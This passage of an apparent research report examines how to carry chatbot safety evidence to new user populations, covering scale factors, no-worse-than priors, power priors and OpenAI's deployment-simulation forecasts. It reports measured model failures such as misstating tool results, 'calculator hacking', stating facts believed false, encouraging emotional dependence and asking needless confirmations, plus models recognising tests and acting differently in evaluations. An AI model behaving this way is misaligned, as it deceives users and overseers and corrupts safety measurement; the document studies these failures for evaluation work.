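| ChatGPT, worldwide | ChatGPT, Brazil or Colombia | Images and other media | 7.8% | over 10% | at least 1.3 |
| Claude, weekdays | Claude, weekends | Personal use | about 35% | just under 50% | 1.4 |
| Claude in businesses' software | Claude app | Teaching and coursework | 4% | 16% | 4 |
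| Claude, worldwide | Claude, Brazil | Translation and language learning | not given | not given | about 6 |
| Claude, average day in May | Claude, 14 April | Tax | not given | not given | 8 |

Broad classes of use, such as work, differ little between countries, but narrower ones differ by factors of four to eight. The largest ratio in the table comes from a change of date within the same population, since 14 April is the day before Americans' tax returns are due. The weekend figures matter more for safety, because conversations then shift towards emotional support and medical questions. A developer that tested a product only among office workers during the week would have missed some of the ways those same people use it.

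None of these classes is as rare or as dangerous as the chatbot's crisis class, so they don't show whether a factor of 50 is typical. The nearest figures come from RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The odds were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14, according to HealthDay. A developer that admits younger teenagers may therefore get fewer such conversations per user than it feared, though each one may carry more risk. However, the survey counts people, so it doesn't provide the shares of conversations needed to calculate the scale factor.

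The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year also suggests that a profile measured before a launch will soon be out of date. The users change too. OpenAI found that in France and Czechia, the share of ChatGPT messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. If the crisis share in the target population were 10% instead of the expected 5%, the chatbot's bound would double to 300 per million.

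### Who chooses the classes?

S depends on how a developer divides use into classes. If the developer merges two classes, the ratio for the merged class lies between the two original ratios, so merging can lower S but never raise it. If a single class contains all use, S is 1. A developer can therefore make S small by choosing broad classes.

Dividing classes has the opposite effect. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 crisis conversations were with people who showed signs of psychosis, and such people will account for 0.5% of conversations in the target population. If they are a separate class, their share grows from 0.002% to 0.5%, so S is 250 and the bound is about 750 per million. If the developer keeps dividing, it will eventually reach a class with no old conversations. No choice of classes is neutral, but an outside assessor could at least require the developer to choose its classes before comparing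 the populations.

Ready-made classes reflect their designers' interests. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who do paid online tasks. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, so the ratio of that class's shares in any two of these countries would be at most 1.2. They also sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics, then used a program to find topics in each country separately. This turned up religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil, all of which had been grouped under broader topics in OpenAI's list. "Practical guidance", for example, covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. The participants were volunteers and don't represent their countries,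 but this doesn't affect the point about topics.

The risky classes are also the hardest for outsiders to see. Anthropic removed conversations flagged as possible safety violations from its January data on countries, and it doesn't report combinations of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 users. Its finer clusters of requests must have at least 500 conversations from 250 users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, but they mean only the developer can calculate S for a class like the chatbot's.

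Even the developer relies on a model to sort conversations, as Anthropic does when it asks Claude to label them. Crisis conversations are so rare that a low false-alarm rate still matters. If the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 500 of the 1,000 conversations labeled "crisis" will be ordinary. If the other 500 are the only real crisis conversations, the bound for a target population with 5% in crisis is 300 per million.

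### When does a class keep its failure rate?

The scale factor corrects for a new mix of classes, on the assumption that each class fails as often as before. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out in *External Validity* when such an assumption is justified. In their first example, researchers in Los Angeles measure the effect of a treatment in each age group and want to predict its average effect in New York, where people are older. They can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution, just as the formula for Q weights class rates by the new profile. This works if people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

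In the second example, the researchers have recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect the response to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. New Yorkers may be much older than Angelenos with the same proficiency, and will then respond differently. But if the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the average effect is the same in both. The Los Angeles figure then needs no adjustment, and weighting it by proficiency can create an error. Because nobody recorded age, the researchers can't tell from the data which is the case, and have to know why proficiency differs.

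"Emotional crisis" may be a label like language proficiency. The classifier assigns it based on what people write, but the chatbot's chance of failing may depend on how much danger they are in, which nobody recorded. If most people in this class are venting after a bad day in the source population but are in acute danger in the target population, the class's failure rate will be higher in the target population. If the rate could be three times as high, the bound rises from 150 to 450 per million, and this increase could not be detected from the old record.

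The same label can also cover different tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations and found that many depended on Australian laws, regulators and public services. A chatbot that answers tenancy questions correctly for Americans could get them wrong for Australians, although both sets would be labelled "legal questions".

Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of what influences what and marking every part that might work differently in the two populations. Leaving a part unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both, an assumption others can then challenge. The class rates carry over if the classes account for every route by which a marked difference could affect the outcome. They mainly discuss experiments, but they say the approach can also carry statistical findings from one observational study to another,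 which is closer to what a safety record requires.

The chatbot's developer could handle a difference in severity by recording severity and dividing the crisis class by it. A new language is harder to handle because it may change the chatbot's replies, and reweighting English conversations can't correct for that. Attackers who choose their requests to cause failures break the assumption in every class. The method also requires the developer to know, at least roughly, where the two populations differ, which the developer may not know before anyone in the target population has used the product.

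Using evidence from the target population avoids the assumption, and the developer may need fewer conversations than the size of the old record suggests. By the rule of three, 20,000 clean conversations from the target population would give a bound of 150 per million, the same bound as the million conversations from the source population. They would also include the effects of severity, language and local law, which the old record could not.

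## How much can a belief that the new users are no riskier add?

An assessor may have good reason to think that new users are no riskier than the old ones without being able to prove it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed this kind of belief as the probability that the failure rate after a change is no higher than before it. This probability, written φ, is the assessor's *no-worse-than belief*. They wrote about replacing an old system with a new one, but they believe the same mathematics applies when one system moves between environments. Industries had long used informal versions of this belief, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified them.

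### A car moves from city A to city B

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* works out what φ is worth for a driverless car that has driven without a fatality in city A and is about to move to city B. The claim is that its death rate in city B is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the average for human drivers. (One sentence of the paper describes this target as a hundred times safer than humans, which is actually the engineering goal.)

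The assessor starts with three beliefs. They are 90% confident (θ = 0.9) that the car meets the engineering goal in city A, a death rate of at most ε, which is a hundredth of p. They assign probability φ to city B being no more dangerous for the car than city A. They are certain that the death rate in each city is at least l = 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

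As in the one-city model, the method uses the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. It contains only three possibilities:

| Possibility | Death rate in A | Death rate in B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities safe | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| Both cities unsafe | just above p | just above p | 1 − θ |
| Only A safe | l | just above p | 1 − φ |

All the doubt about whether city B is at least as safe as city A is assigned to the case where city A is as safe as physically possible and city B is slightly too dangerous.

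After a clean miles in city A and b clean miles in city B, each possibility gets a weight, which is its prior probability times the chance that it would produce both clean records:

both safe = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(a + b)

both unsafe = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(a + b)

only A safe = (1 − φ) × (1 − l)^a × (1 − p)^b

The confidence that city B meets the limit is the "both safe" weight divided by the sum of all three weights. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, which is 10% here, the worst-case confidence is zero.

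In the one-city model, 69 million clean miles were enough for 95% confidence about city A. If φ = 1, they are also enough for city B, because the "only A safe" case disappears and every mile in A counts as a mile in B. If φ = 0.99, the car needs about 19 million clean miles in B. If φ = 0.8, it needs about 170 million according to the paper, though the paper's formula gives 177 million.

So an assessor who thinks city B is probably no worse than city A needs more than twice as many miles in B as were needed in A, where there was no earlier record. This is because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to A. For B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A, which in the worst case leaves a 70% prior probability that B is safe.

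Even an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A (φ = 1) can't always treat A's record as if it were B's. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the probability distribution for A's failure rate as the prior for B can underestimate B's expected failure rate, even though it seems cautious. In one of their examples, A's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and B then passes 10,000 tests. Using A's distribution as the prior gives B an expected rate of 0.83 per 10,000, but the worst case is 1.38 per 10,000. This is because, if A has a high failure rate, B's may be somewhat lower, which makes B more likely to pass the tests even though it can still do harm.

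### Why a very long record can count against the new city

The next table, calculated from the same formula, shows how many million clean miles city B needs for 95% confidence.

| Clean miles in A | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 79 | 194 |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 | 177 |
| 358 million | 0 | 0 | 161 |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 |
| 50 billion | 0 | 362 | 662 |

At first, clean miles in A reduce the requirement because they make it implausible that both cities are unsafe. But with φ = 0.8, the requirement never drops below 161 million miles, and it starts to rise after 358 million miles in A.

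By then, the remaining question is whether both cities are safe or only A is. A car with a death rate of exactly ε would cause one death every 9 billion miles on average, so tens of billions of clean miles in A suggest that its rate is below ε. Under the worst-case prior, A's rate can be below ε only if B is unsafe, so these miles also count as evidence that B is unsafe. Eventually, every 99 further clean miles in A add one mile to the requirement in B.

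The reasoning has some merit, even though nobody will drive 50 billion miles before moving to a second city. A chatbot may have an extremely good record among office workers because of what office workers ask. The better the record, the more likely it is that the first population was unusually easy, and an overall φ of 0.8 doesn't rule this out.

An assessor can exclude it by holding a stronger belief. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers someone who believes with probability φ that B is no worse than A *whatever A's true rate is*, a condition called unconditional improvement. As the clean record in A grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in B approaches the value that the one-city formula gives for the miles driven in B, with φ in place of θ. With no driving in B, that limit is φ. An endless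 clean record in A therefore gives the same confidence in B as a prior probability of φ that B meets the engineering goal. If φ = 0.8, the car still needs about 144 million clean miles in B.

One example of unconditional improvement is a system that gains an independent safety monitor, which should prevent some failures however many there were before. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe a case closer to a change of users. Engineers test a system in an environment where the riskiest kinds of input are deliberately more common than in real use, while each kind keeps its own failure rate. The failure rate in real use must then be lower than in testing, whatever the testing rate was. A chatbot that moved from a population where 5% of conversations involve a crisis to one where 0.1% do would fit, if crisis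 conversations were equally difficult in both.

### A model in which the benefit levels off

The 2026 model by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gives milder results. It covers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with use measured in driving scenarios. The limit is one failure in 1,000 scenarios, the engineering goal is one in 10,000, and φ is 0.9. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence that summer driving meets the limit is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

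This model, unlike the two-city model, gives the new conditions their own prior. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets the engineering goal in winter, and separately 80% confident that it does so in summer. Salako and colleagues published formulas with and without such a separate prior. For the winter and summer figures, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 500 summer scenarios without the separate prior and about 160 with it. The winter record adds less in the second case because the separate prior already gives summer driving more support. The final confidence is still higher with the separate prior, at 85% instead of 81%.

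The separate prior also makes a large difference for the two-city car. With φ = 0.8 and 69 million clean miles in A, it cuts the miles required in B from 177 million to 81 million. That is still more than the 69 million required if the assessor had the same prior for B and had never heard of city A.

But the separate prior doesn't explain the levelling off. Under Salako and colleagues' formula, confidence in summer driving peaks after about 2,200 clean winter scenarios and then declines. After 10,000 it is 76%, lower than the 83% with no winter record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stopped at 1,000, before the decline begins.

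The paper's confidence figures also seem too high. It omits the proof and refers readers to the earlier papers, but the 2021 formula gives 83% and 85%, not the reported 84.4% and 89.9%. A prior that satisfies all the paper's stated beliefs yields the lower figures, so the higher ones can't be the worst case.

### Where would φ come from for a chatbot?

In the running example, the share of conversations with people in crisis rises from 0.1% to 5%. This gives the developer strong reason to think the target population is riskier, so φ should be close to zero and the two-population formula gives no support for a launch. The scale factor is the better tool for a known change in the mix. The developer could still believe that crisis conversations are no riskier in the target population than in the old one, but then only the 1,000 crisis conversations in the old record would count as evidence.

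Suppose instead that the new users' mix of requests looks much the same. The developer's limit is again 100 failures per million conversations, and its assessor was initially 90% confident that the rate in the source population was at most 1 per million. After a million clean conversations there, the two-city formula gives these results:

| φ | Confidence with no new conversations | Clean new conversations needed for 95% |
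|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 11,000 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 19,000 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 27,000 |

The rule of three, which uses no old record and no prior beliefs, requires 30,000 new conversations. With φ = 0.8, a million old conversations reduce the number of new ones the developer needs by about 3,000. With φ = 0.99, they remove the need for new ones. Whether the developer needs to test at all depends on whether their doubt is nearer 1% or 10%, which few people could tell by introspection.

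Evidence about the new conditions can support a high φ, but it rarely gives a specific value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify their 0.9 by noting that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. This is a good reason to expect summer to be safer, but no calculation leads from those percentages to 0.9. The researchers leave a proper link between the percentages and that value to future work.

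A developer could estimate the probability that new users are no riskier from the track record of similar changes. Salako and colleagues recommend prudent use of this kind of historical evidence. If a developer had expanded to new populations ten times and the failure rate had never risen, the chance that the next expansion wouldn't raise it either would be 11/12, or about 92%, under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such runs. Reaching 99% would take 98 such expansions. The developer would also have to know that the rate hadn't risen, which is hard to establish if it recorded no failures before or after. It could compare rates of more common faults instead, but it would have to assume that serious failures follow the same pattern.

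Littlewood and colleagues give a famous example of a mistaken no-worse-than belief. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5. They believed the new rocket would be no harsher on it, but the platform's software failed on Ariane 5's first flight in 1996, and the failure destroyed the rocket.

When φ is a guess, Littlewood and colleagues suggest checking how sensitive the conclusion is to it. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable result. A chatbot developer can usually be cautious, because collecting 27,000 conversations in a limited release takes little effort for a company that already has a million, and is much easier than defending φ = 0.99.

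### Discounting old data, as medical statisticians do

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use data from earlier trials to supplement a small new one. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review the methods, several of which give old data less weight than new data. The simplest is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data (their probability at each possible failure rate) to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. A clean record of N conversations has likelihood (1 − q)^N at failure rate q, so the discounted record has likelihood (1 − q)^(a₀ × N), the same as a clean record of a₀ × N conversations.

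Scaling by 50 for the change in the crisis share has the same effect as using a power prior with a₀ = 0.02, which counts the million old conversations as 20,000. Another 10,000 clean conversations from the target population would bring the total to 30,000 and lower the bound to the developer's limit of 100 per million. Any doubt about language or severity would call for a smaller a₀.

With a fixed a₀, a longer old record always lowers the bound, which is reassuring but can mislead. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the discount that gives the best predictions on average when the true rates differ. For a single failure rate, the number of conversations E that the old record should count as is given by

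1/E = 1/N + 2D

where D measures how far apart the two populations' true failure rates are. If D is zero, the old record counts in full. If D is anything else, E can never exceed 1/(2D), however long the record. With true rates of 1 and 2 per million, the cap is about 1.6 million conversations. A record of 1 million should then count as about 620,000, and one of 100 million as about 1.6 million. These figures are rough because Reznik's formula assumes large samples, and 1.6 million conversations would contain only one or two failures at such rates.

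In both Reznik's result and the two-city model, a record from the wrong population has limited value, however long it is. But Reznik's formula minimises average prediction error, while the conservative method guards against the worst case. Extra clean use can reduce confidence only under the conservative method.

The developer doesn't know D. Reznik finds that an estimate of the right order of magnitude is good enough, but a clean record doesn't provide even that. The adaptive methods that Chen and colleagues review address this problem by giving old data less weight if they conflict with the new data. When failures are rare, however, the data may show no conflict. If the true rate in the target population were 150 per million, 5,000 new conversations would still have a 47% chance of being clean. The two records would then appear to agree, and an adaptive method could borrow heavily from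 the old one when it should not.

### Records from several populations

Another approach in Chen and colleagues' review, the hierarchical model, assumes that each population has its own failure rate and that all the rates come from a common distribution. The closer together the rates in past populations were, the more they influence the prediction for the next one. A single old population contains no information about how much rates vary between populations, so the prediction depends on what the analyst assumed about that variation.

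Records from several populations can supply that information. Suppose the chatbot's million clean conversations came from ten populations, with 100,000 from each. A population with a failure rate of 100 per million would have produced ten failures on average and had almost no chance of a clean record, so the developer can be nearly certain that all ten were below its limit. If these ten were a random sample of the populations it might enter, then with 95% confidence at most 26% of such populations exceed the limit. If all million conversations came from one population, the bound would be 95%, which is almost useless. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 clean populations.

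Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, use similar reasoning about software built by the same process. They explain that many clean runs of one program show that this program is reliable, whereas clean records from several programs are evidence about the process that will produce the next one. For a chatbot, the programs correspond to user populations, and the next program corresponds to the population the developer wants to know about.

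The random-sample assumption is weak because companies tend to launch first where they expect the least trouble. Ten successes among English-speaking adults may therefore be poor evidence about teenagers or Hindi speakers. Littlewood and colleagues have a related objection to hierarchical models. They say it is often hard to show that software systems or their uses are similar enough to share a distribution, and that few assessors can justify a prior for that distribution's shape.

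Medical statisticians partly address this by giving each old source its own discount. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version that links the discounts through a hierarchical model, so sources can differ in weight but still share information. A developer entering India could give its record from Pakistan more weight than its record from Australia, but with no failures anywhere, the weights would again depend mainly on judgement.

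Adding all the records into one total loses much of this information. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to treating all clean miles as equal when some come from empty motorways and others from crowded streets. Popov instead gives each set of driving conditions its own accident rate, and the assessor is also uncertain how common the conditions are. With invented but plausible inputs, the forecast can become more pessimistic after accident-free driving. This can happen when the car meets dangerous conditions more often than the assessor expected and the clean miles are too few to offset the added risk.

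The same could happen during a chatbot launch. If the first 1,000 conversations in the target population were all clean, but 100 of them were with people in crisis instead of the expected 50, the developer would learn that the population is riskier than it had thought. A running total of clean conversations would rise by 1,000 without showing this.

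## How accurate are forecasts made from earlier users' conversations?

A bound calculated from a clean record is hard to check because nobody learns the true failure rate. ChatGPT fails often enough for OpenAI to measure its failure rates, so the company can forecast a new model's rates from earlier users' conversations and compare the forecasts with the rates measured after release. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst was wrong by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the outcomes, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

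### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut the conversation off after it. The model awaiting release then writes the next reply. A language model grader checks each reply for a particular kind of failure, and the forecast is the share of replies that contain it. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations to find the actual rate.

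The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The study compares 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the actual rates.

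The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than a month after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

One reason to replay real conversations is that models recognise artificial tests. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of a study by Williams and colleagues, reports that when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

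*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models as agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. All six had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. So a record from artificial tests can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

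### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

Across the 60 comparisons, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as ratios. The rates ranged from about one failure per 100,000 replies to several hundred, and over such a wide range a method can get a high correlation just by separating common failures from rare ones. The median error is easier to interpret. It was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, so a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies would typically mean an actual rate of about 7 or 15.

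The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 alongside the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
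| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. The rate at which ChatGPT misreported its tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. No one could have predicted that increase from GPT-5.2's record. In the last row, the old record would have predicted the rate much better than the simulation did.

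The self-harm row shows a rate of 3.7 failures per 100,000 replies, or 37 per million. If the example chatbot were as safe as ChatGPT by this measure, its developer would be very unlikely to see no failures in a million conversations. A developer that does see none should wonder whether its monitoring is missing some.

In a planned comparison, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did not beat a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference well within chance (p = 0.66). By the published figures, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

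A clerical mistake also affected the result. The researchers first registered GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less accurate as forecasts than they were. With that error, the simulation had the better average score, but the difference was still not significant. Twenty kinds of failure are too few to tell apart two methods with such similar scores.

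The researchers stress that the simulation did better where it mattered, on the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than the old rates for 8 of them. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the group includes only failures for which the old rates were wrong by at least that factor. The simulation was closer for only three of the other nine, and a developer doesn't know before a launch which group a failure belongs to.

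More usefully, the simulation often predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three launches, it got the direction right for 84% of the failures whose rates changed by at least 1.5. For the forbidden content among them, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 erred mostly in the dangerous direction: 12 of the 20 were too low, seven were too high and one was exact to the published precision. All nine that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low, including those for emotional dependence and delusional beliefs. A developer using such forecasts to decide on a launch should therefore allow for larger underestimates than a median error of 1.5 suggests.

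### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. To find out why the forecast was so low, Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own users' conversations and compared their failure rate with that of the original replies. Any gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. They then compared the new replies' failure rate with that of the replies GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the simulation were the same, so this gap had to come from the conversations.

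Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since corrected the software. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5.

The 2.5 figure is more relevant for a developer who wants to move an unchanged chatbot to new users, because it isolates the effect of using one set of conversations to predict failures in another. But both sets came from the same product, only a few months apart. Even within that period, failure rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

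Later results suggest the simulation has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports a median error of 1.2 for a simulation of GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. That figure excludes any error from a change of users or model. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but later changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the actual rates.

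Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to imitate the tools' responses. They then had a judge model choose between one real and one simulated version. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to networks, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

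### Predicting today's failures from conversations in 2023

Williams and colleagues ran a more demanding test of transfer using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. The team drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They then compared the failure rates of these replies with those among ChatGPT's users two or three years later.

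Forecasts from WildChat, which contains conversations from an earlier group of volunteers, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The average error was therefore about 40% larger, a surprisingly small increase. The models and graders were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

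Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar comparison with five models and 19 kinds of failure. The correlation between WildChat forecasts and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate.

That wide range matters more for a launch decision than the average. Suppose the example chatbot's developer wants to stay within its limit of 100 failures per million conversations even if a forecast of this kind is 11 times too low. The forecast would then have to be about 9 per million or lower. A sample of 100,000 conversations can't establish a rate that low, because even with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per million.

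The errors for six failures connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times those for the other failures, according to Sheahan and Carroll. They also report an average error of only 3.6 for all the misaligned behaviours, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Larger errors for the agent failures make sense either way, because a model had few chances to misreport a long piece of work in the WildChat conversations they sampled. About two-thirds of those conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of nothing but a greeting.

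The usage profile may matter in the same way for the example chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll had expected that people who volunteered their chats for publication might avoid sensitive subjects. If so, a collection like WildChat would contain few conversations with people in crisis and be a poor basis for forecasting failures among them. The average error of 2.44 doesn't rule this out, because it comes from two general-purpose groups of chatbot users and 20 mostly unrelated failures. The error could be much larger for one failure in a population where the relevant conversations are 50 times as common, which is the case the worst-case scale factor covers.

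WildChat seems good enough for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had another model flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated audit developed at Anthropic that uses invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The order of models may therefore transfer between very different kinds of use even when the rates of misalignment do not. But Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why the rankings agree. Both tests may mostly be detecting ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious failures Petri is meant to find.

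### The users outside the sample

The ChatGPT data exclude OpenAI's staff and users of Codex, its coding agent, as well as the groups mentioned earlier, such as enterprise customers and people using temporary chats. The same exclusions apply to both the forecasts and the actual rates, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether a forecast from the included users would hold for the excluded ones.

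The data exclude traffic from other companies' software, so a bank that wants to put one of these models into its own app can't use the median error of 1.5 as a guide. The exclusion of temporary chats is more worrying. People may choose them because a subject is private, and the sample would then have too few of the conversations where unsafe advice would matter most. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The researchers also publish only totals across the users they included, so readers can't test a forecast from one country or age group against the outcome in another.

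Williams and colleagues studied only launches to ChatGPT's existing users, whose habits change gradually, and none to a new population. They warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A sudden change in who uses it would raise the same difficulty, because the old conversations would not contain the new requests.

OpenAI has been careful about applying results from one group of users to an obviously different group. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it replayed its own employees' coding sessions and found serious misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases. It treated this as evidence about internal use and said that differences in usage made it a poor direct measure of safety for outside customers. OpenAI still uses the method on staff traffic, and reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6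 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Deployment simulation also grades only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, their graders looked only at the final reply, so harm that builds up over months with the same user would not appear in either the forecast or the actual rate.

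### Forecasting a failure that nobody has seen

According to OpenAI, its simulations can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues could still make a limited claim about new kinds of failure, because their audit of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found none. If a new kind had occurred more than about 29 times per million, it would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in the sample. The claim holds only if the audit recognises every new kind that appears at least ten times. The only direct evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking when it was new, but that failure was fairly common.

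Forecasting rarer failures requires more information from each query than whether the model failed once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would show the behaviour if sent the same query again. A query that produced a safe answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. A developer can compare these probabilities to see how close its riskiest queries came to failing.

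Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities follow a pattern as the number of queries grows. Write p(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the pattern is

−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the developer estimates from the ten riskiest queries in its test. The form of the equation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

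Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step does the same, the exponent falls to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so one query in 10,000 would have a probability above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 above about 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but could still forecast that 100,000 queries would include one that fails about one time in 60.

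To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of the model writing one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of answers.

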